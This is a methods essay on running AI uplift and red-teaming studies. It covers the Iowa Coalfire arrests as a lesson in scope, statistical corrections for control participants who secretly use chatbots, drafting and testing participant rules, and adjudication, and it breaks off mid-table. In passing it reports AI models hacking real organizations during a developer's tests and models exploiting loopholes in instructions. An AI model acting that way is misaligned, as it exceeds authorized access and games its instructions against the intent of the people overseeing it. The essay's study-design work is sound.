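A scope dispute in ordinary security testing landed two testers in jail. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. Early on September 11, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm. According to KrebsOnSecurity, they waited for the police and showed a letter describing the job, with the phone numbers of state employees who could confirm it. The deputies seemed satisfied, but the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, then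 arrived and arrested the two men. They spent nearly 24 hours in jail on burglary charges.

Security Boulevard's *The Beans, Shall We Say, Have Been Spilt* (2019) lists the five documents that made up the contract. SecureWorld (2019) quotes the two most important. The rules of engagement allowed a physical test "during the day and evening" with "limited physical bypass". A separate authorization prohibited "alarm subversion" and "force-open doors".

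These terms left at least three questions open:

- **The door.** The testers had used a tool to get through a locked door. Leonard took this as forcing it open, which the authorization prohibited. But "limited physical bypass" presumably allows some way of getting past a lock, and nothing in the quoted wording says where bypassing ends and forcing begins.
- **The hour.** The men entered after midnight, which most people wouldn't call evening. Court officials said they hadn't expected tests outside business hours at all, though their own document mentioned the evening. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) say the client had specifically asked them to focus on covert entry after hours.
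- **The building.** The state's courts used the courthouse, but the county provided its security. Coalfire's chief executive later said the firm hadn't realized that the state owned some things and the county others.

Leonard also said the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. Clearer wording wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, because it was about what happened.

The letter didn't work as intended either. One of the people it listed didn't answer the phone, and another said he didn't think the men had permission to break in. The same paperwork worked at another building in the project, where the people checking it agreed about what it meant. By the testers' account, a state trooper there checked their authorization and let them continue.

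The court administration initially said it had not intended or anticipated "forced entry into a building". A week after the arrests, it said it and Coalfire had "different interpretations of the scope of the agreement". The state then hired a law firm to investigate. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the investigators found the contract ambiguous and the testing poorly supervised, but found no deception or ill intent. They thought the biggest problem was that nobody had considered the effect on the counties. They were also unsure whether the state's authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

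Iowa's chief justice responded by banning physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. He also required a lawyer to review every contract and court administrators to consult local officials. These rules removed the ambiguity, but they also ruled out the kind of test that had found the weaknesses. DeMercurio and Wynn complain that such restrictions create blind spots, and they have a point, because burglars can break in after hours.

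Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The two men sued the county and the sheriff. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), reports in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the case ended on January 21, 2026, with a $600,000 settlement. He called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts.

DeMercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. The size of the payment suggests that the county had a weak case, but a settlement isn't a court ruling on what the contract meant. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard insisted only he could authorize such work at the courthouse, and continued to call the men's actions illegal after prosecutors dropped the charges. If he was right about his authority, clearer wording about doors wouldn't have helped, because the wrong people had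 signed the contract.

### What rules of engagement contain

Despite the result in Iowa, the contract covered points that instructions for AI red-teamers often omit. STAR's template, for example, describes the target and the style of attack in detail but does not cover legal protection or other people's systems. It hardly needed to, because participants could only exchange text with a model on the researchers' platform. The middle column of the table is based on the Iowa documents and Anthropic's bounty policy.

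| Question | What security testers get | What an AI red-teamer might need |
|---|---|---|
| What may I touch? | Named locations or systems | The model version and any accounts, files or websites it can reach |
| When? | Permitted hours | Start and end dates, and what happens if the model changes |
| How? | Lists of permitted and forbidden methods | Whether other AI systems or automated attacks are allowed |
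| When do I stop? | Once the flaw is proved | Whether a partial harmful answer is enough |
| What do I do with what I find? | Keep no data and report any access | Where to store dangerous output and who may see it |
| Who can vouch for me? | A letter with names and phone numbers | A contact who can stop the platform from suspending the account |
| What if I make an honest mistake? | A conditional promise of no legal action | The same, with examples |

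The stopping rule matters especially for dangerous subjects. If success requires a complete and accurate answer, red-teamers have an incentive to extract more hazardous material than they need to show that the safeguards failed. A scope rule can require them to stop earlier, but then the success criterion has to accept a partial answer, so researchers have to write the two rules together.

Scope also matters more when the AI can act for itself than when it only writes text, because an agent with internet access can reach systems whose owners never agreed to a test. According to Chowdhary, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked real organizations in three incidents during the company's own tests. Instructions for red-teaming such an agent need to cover which systems it may access, as well as which ones the red-teamer may.

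Security testing is still an incomplete model. After the charges were dropped, Coalfire's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that the industry had no standard for the legal and contractual side of such work. Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, put more of the blame on testing companies for not educating their customers. He wanted every tester to ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner had all agreed. For an AI agent, the equivalent list would include the model's developer, the owner of every account the agent uses and the operator of every outside service it can reach.

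## How rule-breaking and loopholes bias the results

Control participants who secretly use a chatbot and developers who leave tasks off a list both tend to make AI look less useful than it is. Researchers can often estimate how much secret chatbot use shifts the result, but they usually can't do the same for omitted tasks, because nobody timed those tasks. Other loopholes make AI look more useful than it is, so researchers can't assume that cheating only leads them to underestimate its usefulness.

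### Secret AI use in the control group

Let p1 be the success rate with AI and p0 the rate without it, and let a share c of the control group secretly use AI. If the secret users do as well as the AI group, then

observed control rate = (1 − c) × p0 + c × p1

Subtracting this from p1 gives

observed difference = (1 − c) × (p1 − p0)

Zhang and colleagues found rates of about 17% with AI and 5% without. If these were the true rates and a fifth of the controls cheated by using AI (a figure invented for this example), the control rate would become 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 17 = 7.4%. The difference would fall from 12 points to 9.6, and the ratio would fall from 3.4 to 2.3. The ratio falls proportionally more because the control rate is small to begin with, so cheating raises it by almost half.

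The same formula can also estimate the true unaided rate from the 5% that Zhang and colleagues measured, which may already include some secret AI use. If a fifth of their controls had cheated, the true unaided rate would be 2% and the true uplift 15 points. If cheaters did as well as the AI group, no more than about 29% of controls can have cheated, because a larger share would have pushed the control rate above 5% even if no other control had succeeded.

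Contamination also makes a study less likely to detect a real effect. If a fraction c of the controls cheat, the required sample size grows by a factor of roughly 1 / (1 − c)², so a trial that expects a fifth of its controls to cheat needs about 56% more participants.

### Dividing by actual use

Researchers who know how many people used AI in each group can undo the dilution:

corrected difference = observed difference / (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

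If everyone in the AI group used AI, this gives 9.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 12 points. Statisticians call the result a complier average causal effect. Compliers are people who use AI when assigned to it and don't when told not to. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting this estimate as a check on an intention-to-treat analysis, which remains the main result.

The correction needs several assumptions besides random assignment:

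- Assignment affects results only through AI use. This fails if control participants sulk about missing out and stop trying.
- Nobody would use AI only when forbidden to.
- One person's AI use doesn't affect another person's result, so there is no spillover between the groups.
- The researchers know who used AI, and "used" means the same thing in both groups.

Vague rules undermine the last assumption most, because the same data give different estimates depending on how the researchers define "using AI". If a survey catches only half of the cheating, the researchers divide by 0.9 and get 10.7 points, which is too low. If they instead count all the cheaters plus another fifth of the controls, who glimpsed a search summary and gained nothing from it, they divide by 0.6 and get 16 points, which is too high.

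Even a perfect correction estimates the effect only for compliers. People who would use AI in either group add nothing to the observed difference. If they made up 20% of participants and AI raised their success rate by 30 points, compared with 12 for compliers, the average effect for everybody would be 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 30 = 15.6 points, but the corrected estimate would still be 12.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, correcting for who actually used AI changes the result only slightly. At most 75 of the 77 people in the AI group used it, because two left within 48 hours without opening the tools. Four of the 76 controls admitted using it. Dividing the 13.6-point gap in cell culture by the difference in use gives about 15 points, or about 16 if the seven controls who skipped the survey question all used AI too. The four who admitted it described only occasional use, so even 15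 may be too high, unless other controls used AI without reporting it.

### Deciding in advance what happens to rule-breakers

Drug trials have a similar problem when patients take medicines the study forbids. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for such trials, covers it in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The guideline calls anything that happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means, or whether it exists, an "intercurrent event". Researchers should decide how to treat these events before they design the trial, because the choice determines which question the trial answers.

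The guideline describes five strategies. This table applies them to the invented study in which a fifth of the controls cheat.

| Strategy | Treatment of a control participant who secretly uses a chatbot | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Keep the result as it is | 9.6 points |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result the person would have had without the chatbot | 12 points, if the estimate is right |
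| Composite | Count the person as having failed to do the task unaided | 13 points |
| While on treatment | Use only the person's progress before opening the chatbot | Depends on when they opened it |
| Principal stratum | Estimate the effect only for people who would follow the rules in either group | 12 points |

An intention-to-treat analysis follows the first strategy, and a complier effect is an example of the last. None of the five is correct for every purpose. A school deciding whether to offer chatbots may want the first, since some pupils without official access will use chatbots anyway. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot adds compared with working unaided needs the second.

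The hypothetical strategy can itself be vague. ICH points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medicine was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. Likewise, a control participant might do without a chatbot because the researchers blocked it or because the task was going well. Only the first case describes what would happen under an effective ban.

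Hong and colleagues followed this framework and chose the treatment policy strategy for their main result, both for people who dropped out and for those who broke the rules. That result is therefore the effect of being assigned to AI, including any cheating. For how quickly people succeeded, they used a hypothetical strategy instead. They fixed these choices after the trial had started, which is later than ICH advises, but before they knew who was in which group, so they could not pick the strategy that gave the most favorable result.

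Intention-to-treat analysis is considered cautious because contamination usually shrinks the measured effect. That caution is useful when a company wants to show that its product helps, but not when it wants to show that its model gives criminals no meaningful help, because a badly enforced ban on AI use then makes the model look safer. ICH gives a similar warning about trials meant to show that two drugs are equivalent, where other medication can make the groups look alike. When the aim is to show that a model gives no meaningful help, researchers should at least report how many people in each group used AI, and when.

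### Removing rule-breakers

A per-protocol analysis, which excludes participants who broke the rules, can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose a chatbot is useless, so everyone does equally well with or without it. In each group, a resourceful fifth of people succeed 20% of the time and everyone else 5%, so both groups score 8%. The resourceful people in the control group also find a way around the ban, and the researchers catch and remove them. The control group's score falls to 5% while the chatbot group's stays at 8%, so the useless chatbot appears to add 3 percentage points.

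The error reverses if the people who cheat are the ones who are stuck. Suppose a fifth of people never succeed and the others succeed 10% of the time, which again averages 8%. Excluding that fifth from the control group raises its success rate to 10%, so the chatbot appears to lower success by 2 percentage points. Intention-to-treat analysis correctly finds no effect in either case.

If researchers exclude control participants who broke the ban on AI, they can't correct the resulting bias by excluding the same kinds of people from the AI group. That group had no ban, so researchers can't tell who would have broken one. ICH warns of "severe bias" in per-protocol results, which include only participants who followed the rules, and says these results may not correspond to any useful estimand.

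Removing similar numbers of people from each group can still bias the results. The per-protocol analysis by Hong and colleagues left out 12 controls and 13 people with AI, mostly for poor attendance. Only two of the people removed from each group had succeeded at cell culture, so the success rate rose in both groups. It rose more in the AI group, which could reflect a real benefit for people who stayed, or different reasons for leaving in the two groups.

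### Tasks that never enter the study

Suppose that a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI. AI saves 60% of the time on 30% of them and 5% on the rest. The true average saving is

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%

If the developer withholds every task in the first group, the study finds 5%. If it withholds only half of them, the other half make up 15% of the original list and the tasks outside the first group make up 70%, so the study finds (0.15 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%) / 0.85 = 14.7%.

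Assuming that all tasks take equally long by hand probably understates the bias. If the tasks where AI helps most take twice as long by hand as the others, the true saving in total time is about 30%, but the study that misses all of those tasks still finds 5%.

Division can correct an estimate for contamination but not for withheld tasks. METR's second developer trial recorded the share of developers who withheld tasks, but the formula requires the share of tasks withheld and the time AI would have saved on them.

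The result can even reverse if developers abandon tasks after assignment. In a hypothetical experiment with ten tasks in each condition, eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take ten hours without AI and four with it. The averages are 3.6 hours without AI and 2.4 with it, so AI saves a third of the time. If developers give up on the two long tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI drops to two hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 20% longer.

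### Results that depend on a few people

Only five controls succeeded in the main comparison by Hong and colleagues, so each accounted for a fifth of the control group's success rate.

In the hypothetical worst case mentioned earlier, all four admitted AI users succeeded, so removing them would leave 1 success among 72 controls. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's would then rise from 0.79 to 3.7. If all four had failed, removing them would leave 5 successes among 72 controls, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

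The same four people would hardly matter in cell culture, where about 42 controls succeeded. Even if all four were among those 42, removing them would only lower the control success rate from 55.3% to 52.8% and raise the ratio from 1.25 to 1.30. A trial with a rare outcome therefore needs much better compliance records than one with a common outcome, even if the same number of people cheat.

Rare outcomes are also sensitive to scoring mistakes. If the true rates are again 17% and 5%, and lenient graders pass 3% of failed attempts in both groups, the measured rates become about 19.5% and 7.9%. The difference barely changes, but the ratio drops from 3.4 to 2.5.

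### Attacks that shouldn't count

Red-teaming results have a similar problem when people claim successes that reviewers would reject. Let v be the share of attempts in which the model genuinely fails, and f the share of the other attempts that red-teamers wrongly claim as failures. If they claim every genuine failure, then

claimed rate = v + (1 − v) × f

If 5% of 1,000 attempts produce genuine failures (v) and red-teamers wrongly claim failures in 4% of the rest (f), they report 50 genuine failures and 38 invalid ones, a claimed rate of 8.8%. A second model with twice the genuine failure rate would have a claimed rate of 13.6%, only about 1.5 times as high. Loose criteria therefore make both models look worse and shrink the relative difference between them.

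Reviewing the claims helps, but the total can be accurate even when the reviewer makes many mistakes. If a reviewer upholds 80% of the genuine claims and 30% of the invalid ones, about 51 claims remain. The verified rate of 5.1% is almost exactly right, but more than a fifth of the verified failures are invalid and the reviewer has rejected ten genuine ones.

If researchers know f, they can correct the claimed rate directly:

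v = (claimed rate − f) / (1 − f)

Here that is (8.8 − 4) / 96, or 5%. But if they think f is 6%, they get 3%. To estimate f well, they need careful reviewers to check a random sample of all attempts, including those nobody claimed as failures.

### Bounds and tipping points

Every correction so far depends on a number that researchers may not have. Without it, they can still calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest results compatible with what they know.

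In a hypothetical control group of 500, 100 people secretly used AI, and the researchers know which ones. Of the 400 who obeyed the rules, 20 succeeded, as did 17 of the 100 who cheated. Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have succeeded without AI. If none would have, the control group's success rate is 20 out of 500, or 4%. If all 100 would have, it is 24%. If 17% of the AI group succeeded, the uplift is between −7 and 13 percentage points, a range too wide to be much use.

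The range narrows if we assume that AI never turns a success into a failure, because then only the 17 cheaters who succeeded could have done so without it. This puts the control rate between 4% and 7.4%, and the uplift between 9.6 and 13 points. Those two uplifts are the treatment policy and composite results from the earlier example, and the true value of 12 points lies between them.

The assumption is reasonable for many tasks but not all. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the cloning task, where the AI group did slightly worse than the controls. Researchers should also report the wide bounds so readers can see how much the results depend on the assumption.

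Researchers can also calculate bounds for withheld tasks if developers record how many they held back. Suppose a study finds a time saving of 5%, developers withheld 30% of their tasks, and all tasks are equally long. If AI wouldn't have slowed anyone down on the missing tasks, the average saving across all tasks lies between 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% and 3.5% + 30% = 33.5%. This range is too wide to be a good estimate, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 5%.

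A tipping-point analysis starts from the conclusion and asks how bad the rule-breaking would have to be to overturn it. ICH mentions it as a way to test whether a result survives when its assumptions fail. Suppose that a company treats 15 points of uplift as dangerous and its study finds 9.6. With the contamination formula, the tipping point is

c = 1 − 9.6 / 15 = 36%

The company's conclusion holds unless more than 36% of the control group secretly used AI. That would be hard to believe in a supervised laboratory with blocked websites, but much easier in an online study where people work at home.

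Secret AI use by controls can't explain why the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure, because too few people in the AI group succeeded. At least two of the five successful controls would have to owe their success to AI for the AI group to come out ahead. Even if all five did, the comparison would be 4 of 77 in the AI group against 0 of 76 controls. Chance alone would produce a gap like that about 6% of the time, which misses the trial's 5% standard for significance.

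Tipping points are harder to calculate when the bias comes from effort or caution, because researchers seldom measure either. The table gives the usual direction of each bias and the records that would help detect it.

| Loophole or rule-breaking | Usual direction of the bias | Data needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls secretly use AI | Uplift too small | Device logs and questions about specific acts, such as reading search summaries |
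| Controls avoid tools the rules allow | Uplift too large | Search logs and a question about what participants thought was banned |
| Controls make little effort | Uplift too large | Time spent working, and a comparison with randomly assigned bonuses |
| Researchers remove rule-breakers | Either direction | Results with and without them, and their skills before the study |
| Participants withhold tasks that suit AI | AI's benefit too small | A full task list made before participants choose, with predicted times |
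| Participants abandon slow tasks when AI is banned | AI's benefit too small | Unfinished tasks in each condition and the time already spent on them |
| Human persuaders secretly use AI | AI's lead usually too small | Typing records and screen recordings |
| A Gatekeeper ignores the AI player | AI wins too rarely | The full conversation, with reply times |
| A human witness in a Turing test barely replies | Machine's score too high when judges compare the two directly | Message counts and lengths for each witness |
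| Red-teamers claim invalid failures | Failure rate too high | Blind review of a random sample of all attempts |
| A developer rejects genuine failures | Failure rate too low | Outside review of rejected reports |

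## Writing, testing and enforcing participant instructions

Most corrections for rule-breaking require a number that nobody recorded, such as how many control participants read AI summaries. Better instructions prevent some of the rule-breaking and make the rest easier to count. Researchers first have to decide how much the instructions should settle in advance.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "do not open a chatbot", specifies what is forbidden before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides exactly what a standard, such as "rely on your own ability", requires when judging what somebody did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually take more effort to write, but standards usually take more effort to use, because people have to work out what a standard requires before they act and the adjudicator has to do the same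 afterwards. If a rule is easier for people to apply to what they are about to do, they are also more likely to behave as its author wanted.

Rules therefore save time in experiments with many participants. Suppose that each participant needs ten minutes to interpret a standard, while a rule takes ten hours to write and two minutes to read. With 150 participants, the standard takes 25 hours in total and the rule takes 15. With eight participants, the standard takes only 80 minutes, while the rule takes more than ten hours. But those eight people may still interpret the standard in several different ways, which harms an experiment more than the lost time does.

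Standards also let researchers decide what "your own ability" meant after seeing the scores. They can then choose which control participants to exclude, and so influence the result. Kelly and colleagues name flexible exclusion rules and undocumented decisions as main causes of false positives and failed replications.

Settling questions early doesn't have to make the instructions long. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a command is from when its detail is decided. For example, "no electronic devices" is a very simple rule. Participants can therefore work from a single page while the adjudicator uses a much longer list of cases, provided the researchers fix both before the study and show the list to anyone who asks.

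Nobody can foresee everything, so some terms stay open, and economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested whether leaving terms open itself causes problems. In their laboratory market, a buyer offered either a fixed price or a range from which the buyer would choose later, and sellers competed for the contract. The winning seller then chose whether to deliver normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points and the buyer 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. When production costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality in 94% of fixed-price deals but only 75% of flexible ones, even though the flexible deals paid them more on average. A seller who was offered a range could hope for a high price and resent a lower one.

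Participants may react to a vague rule in the same way. Someone who thinks "reasonable use of tools" includes search summaries, and is then told it doesn't, may put in less effort. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* that the basic effect persists despite informal agreements and renegotiation, so a friendly clarification may not prevent the resentment.

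However, fixed prices worked well only when sellers had competed to set them. When the experimenters removed the competition, sellers delivered low quality more often under fixed prices too. Participants rarely have any say in their instructions, so making the instructions precise may not be enough to win their goodwill.

### A drafting procedure

These steps are for a ban on tools, but most of them also work for persuaders and red-teamers.

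1. State the purpose in a sentence or two, so that participants can settle small cases themselves.
2. Ban what a tool does instead of naming products. A ban on ChatGPT misses the chatbot that comes out next week, and a ban on "AI" includes the spam filter. The function to ban is whatever help the study's estimand leaves out of the control condition.
3. Give examples on both sides of the line, and take them from close to it. Nobody needs to hear that ChatGPT is a chatbot. The permitted examples matter as much as the forbidden ones, because cautious participants who give up tools they could have used make the measured uplift too large.
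4. Set a default for everything else. "Ask first" suits a laboratory with staff in the next room. In an anonymous online study where nobody is available to answer, "allowed unless listed" is more honest.
5. Cover time, place and other people. These are easy to forget because the researcher pictures the participant alone at a desk during the session.
6. Require participants to report accidents, and promise that a report will cost them nothing.
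7. Name an adjudicator, and say how quickly that person answers.

A list of forbidden acts can give participants ideas. Someone who had never thought of asking a friend to consult a chatbot might think of it after reading that it is against the rules. This risk seems small for tools that participants will come across anyway, such as search summaries, and participants need to know that those are forbidden. Less obvious ways of evading the rules belong on the adjudicator's list rather than in the participant instructions.

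Rules make red-teaming and misuse studies less realistic, because real attackers obey none, but no study could give its participants an attacker's full freedom. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to restrict the possible routes to misuse "in order to be able to study anything at all", and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. The restrictions determine which attack the result is about, so researchers should list the freedoms that a real attacker would have had and the participants did not.

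### "Do not use AI", rewritten

Take a hypothetical two-week study in which the control group answers science questions with web search, while another group also has a chatbot. The researchers want to know how much the chatbot adds to a web without AI-written answers. Their instructions could read:

> 1. This study measures how well people do these tasks with web search and their own thinking. Another group also has a chatbot, and we will compare the two groups.
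> 2. Do not use software that writes, rewrites, summarizes or explains things for you.
> 3. You may not use a chatbot, the AI summary on a search page, or a tool that rewrites your sentences. You may use a search engine, a calculator, a spell-checker that fixes one word at a time, and a program that translates what you read.
> 4. If you are unsure about a tool that this page does not mention, ask before you use it.
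> 5. These rules cover all work on the tasks, on any device, here and at home, from today until you hand in your last answer. You may use AI for anything else.
> 6. Do not ask other people for help with the tasks.
> 7. If you see an AI-written answer by accident, close it, write down the time and carry on. You will not lose pay or your place in the study.
> 8. The rules officer, whose number is on your badge, answers questions within ten minutes and decides what these rules mean. The officer does not know anyone's scores.
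> 9. You may leave the study at any time without giving a reason. We will pay you for the hours you have worked.

This instruction settles most of the cases that "do not use AI" leaves open. It allows translation, prohibits using the search summary, and still applies when the participant is at home. But a participant who wants to use a chatbot could find several loopholes in a few minutes.

| What a participant could argue | New wording |
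|---|---|
| "The extracts under each search result are summaries, so I can't search at all." | Clause 3 adds: "You may read the short extracts under each search result." |
| "A chatbot taught me the subject last night. It never saw the tasks." | Clause 5 ends: "You may use AI for anything unrelated to the tasks and the subjects they cover." |
| "A chatbot wrote my study notes before I signed up." | Clause 5 adds: "Do not use notes that AI wrote for you earlier." |
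| "My friend offered to help. I didn't ask." | Clause 6 becomes: "Do not accept help with the tasks from other people, even if they offer it." |
| "I had an accident on every question, and I reported them all." | Clause 7 adds: "If it happens again, stop and ask the rules officer to fix your settings." |
| "I only read a chatbot conversation that a stranger had posted online." | Clause 2 adds: "Do not read an answer to a task if you know that such software wrote it." |

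Unlike the others, the complaint about search extracts comes from an honest reader. The original wording would have led a careful participant to avoid the tool that the study was supposed to allow.

The last repair is deliberately limited to text that the participant knows is AI-written, so it still permits an unlabeled forum answer written by a chatbot. A stricter clause would forbid something participants can't detect, and the researchers would then have to count honest people as rule-breakers.

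The repair to the accident clause is the weakest, because a participant can still report a deliberate look as an accident and be paid. But the researchers learn when each reported accident happened and how many there were, which is more than most studies have. Penalizing the third accident would mainly teach participants to stop reporting after the second.

The rules surely still have holes, and closing all of them would make the document too long to expect participants to read. The original ban was four words long, and this one had about 220 before the repairs. People read long rules less carefully, and the economists' experiments on payment schemes suggest that extra technical detail can mislead even those who read it. One remedy is to give everyone the full page once and put a single line at the top of each session: "No software that writes, rewrites, summarizes or explains. Not sure?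 Ask." Another is to supply devices that block the search summary, so that participants have fewer clauses to remember.

### Testing a draft

Whoever writes an instruction will struggle to judge whether it is clear, because they already know what it means. Kelly and colleagues recommend asking people to think aloud while they read the instructions, and testing the whole procedure on people who won't be in the main study.

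Comprehension questions work best if they describe cases. "May you use AI?" tests only whether somebody remembers the heading. A better question is: "You search for a word, an AI summary appears, and you have read half of it before you notice. What do you do?" If a third of the pilot group gives the same wrong answer, the problem is probably in the text. In their market experiment, Fehr and colleagues didn't start a session until every participant had correctly answered every question about the possible actions and payoffs. Researchers who do the same should also record first attempts, because anyone can reach the right answer by elimination.

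Comprehension questions reveal confusion about an instruction but not loopholes in it. People look for loopholes when their goals conflict with the instruction, and someone checking a draft as a favor has no such conflict. A pilot can create this conflict by giving readers the rule and a motive ("you want a high score for as little work as possible"), then paying them a few dollars for each action they find that fits the wording but defeats the purpose.

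Such a bounty needs clear rules, or readers will report one loophole as several. The simplest approach is to pay only for the first report of each distinct loophole and to have someone who didn't write the instructions decide which ones count, since the writer will be tempted to say that the rule already covers the case.

Two separate groups of readers also give a rough idea of how many loopholes remain. If one group finds A loopholes, the other finds B, and M appear on both lists, then

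estimated total = A × B / M

Suppose one group finds 12 loopholes and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The groups have found 14 between them, so perhaps one is missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both groups will find the easy loopholes and miss the same hard ones. But if the two lists hardly overlap, the draft clearly isn't ready.

Language models can serve as extra readers of the instructions at almost no cost. Choi and colleagues found that models which exploit a loophole explicitly reason about the ambiguity and the conflicting goals, so whoever wrote the instructions can read how the model reached the loophole. Using several models makes sense because different ones exploited different kinds of ambiguity in these tests. Models can't replace a pilot with people in the building, because they won't have local information, such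 as the fact that the spare laptop in the break room has no blocking software.

A wording also needs testing in its final setting. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes a dispute about how participants had read the word "and". Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, were bank tellers, or how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group can't be larger than the first, yet it got higher estimates. Kahneman's explanation was that people judge by resemblance to a stereotype. Hertwig suspected that some participants had read the phrase as all the bank tellers plus all the active feminists, just as "she invited friends and colleagues" means that she invited both groups.

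Hertwig had some evidence for this from his earlier experiment, in which 30% of the people who judged that phrase asked, unprompted, which meaning was intended. The experimenter told them to use whichever seemed most appropriate. That was a poor answer because it gave participants permission to interpret the same instruction differently.

The three researchers then compared "and" with the clearer "and are", giving each phrase to a different group of students. The figures are average estimates for people like Linda.

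| Phrase | With one other category to judge | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 |
| Both descriptions, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 |
| Both descriptions, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 |

The clearer wording removed the error when the question stood alone but had no effect when participants had another category to judge. With five other categories, the error again appeared under both wordings. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated and extended the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, and concluded that the ambiguity doesn't account for the error when it occurs. This matters for drafting instructions because a neighboring question can cancel the benefit of clearer wording. Participants may misunderstand a tool ban on page six of a consent form even if pilot readers understood it perfectly on its own.

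### Measuring agreement

Researchers can put a number on a draft's clarity by giving two people the same borderline cases and asking which ones the rule allows. The share of cases on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because two people tossing coins would agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

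Suppose two readers judge 40 cases and each calls 20 of them allowed. By chance, they would both say "allowed" in a quarter of the cases and both say "forbidden" in another quarter, so the expected agreement is 0.5. If they actually agree on 30 of the 40, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. If they agree on 38, kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9.

Reviewers in Google DeepMind's STAR study reached a kappa of about 0.5. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to set a minimum for agreement between graders in advance, and give 0.70 as an example for a related measure. The same minimum seems reasonable for people interpreting a rule. With only 40 cases, though, a measured kappa of 0.5 has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way.

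Kappa also depends on which cases the researchers choose. If each reader judges 36 of the 40 cases to be allowed, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and agreeing on 38 gives a kappa of only 0.72. Researchers therefore learn little from a test made up mainly of obvious cases, whatever the score. They should choose cases so that they consider half allowed and half forbidden, with most near the boundary.

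Two readers can also agree and both be wrong. If both think the rule allows translation when the researchers meant to forbid it, kappa will be high and the control group will translate. The researchers should therefore write down their own answers beforehand and compare them with the readers' answers.

### Who decides

Every rule leaves some cases unclear, and an adjudicator has to decide them. The adjudicator is often one of the parties, as with the Gatekeeper in the AI-box games or Anthropic in its bounty program. A party can decide quickly and usually knows the rule's purpose best, but it also benefits from some rulings.

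A neutral panel solves part of this. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent committee of three people chose the participants for the per-protocol analysis. Hong and colleagues also thank one of the three for help with the study's design and operations. That connection is less of a concern because the committee didn't know which group anyone was in. In a small field, hiding the groups is easier than finding experts with no connections, and it probably protects the result better.

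Panels are slow, and they need to see the evidence, which may include private conversations or dangerous output. A small team that can't pay for a panel could exchange adjudicators with another team doing similar work.

The parties can also settle terms before anyone knows whom they will favor. In adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. Hertwig and Kahneman did this for the dispute over "and", with Mellers as arbiter, and Mellers and colleagues turned the experience into a suggested protocol:

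- Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and the arbiter records the predictions.
- Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more experiment.
- The arbiter controls the data and can publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
- The arbiter limits how much each side may write about any disagreement that remains.

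After the collaboration, Hertwig and Kahneman still explained the results differently, but Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes overcome it. A published *Erratum* (2001) credits Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez with an earlier, similar collaboration.

In many arguments about AI capabilities, the developer and its critics could rule on 40 borderline cases together before a study begins. Cathedral and Anthropic, for example, could have agreed beforehand on when the clock started, and then no one would have had to ask whether "under 12 hours" included the failed attempts. Advance terms fail when something happens that neither side thought of, so the two sides also need a panel to decide those cases, using the ones already agreed as a guide.

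Everyday disputes need a faster procedure. Kelly and colleagues recommend a named contact person, a stated response time such as 24 to 48 hours, a list of common questions and a record of all communications. Two days is too long to wait in the middle of a four-hour session, so participants need a default rule to follow until they get an answer. The answer should also go to everyone in the same group. Otherwise, a participant who asks whether grammar checkers are allowed could end up following a different rule from the others.

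A ruling shouldn't apply to work done before it was made. If a participant reasonably read the rules as allowing a grammar checker and used one on Monday, the officer's ban on Tuesday doesn't make that a violation. The researchers can mark the Monday answers and check whether excluding them changes the result.

### Changing a rule during the study

Some rules prove unworkable once people try to follow them. Hong and colleagues made several changes after registering the plan for their trial.

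| Change | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could move on from the pipetting task with errors of up to 10%, while success still required 5% | Day 2 | Few people were passing |
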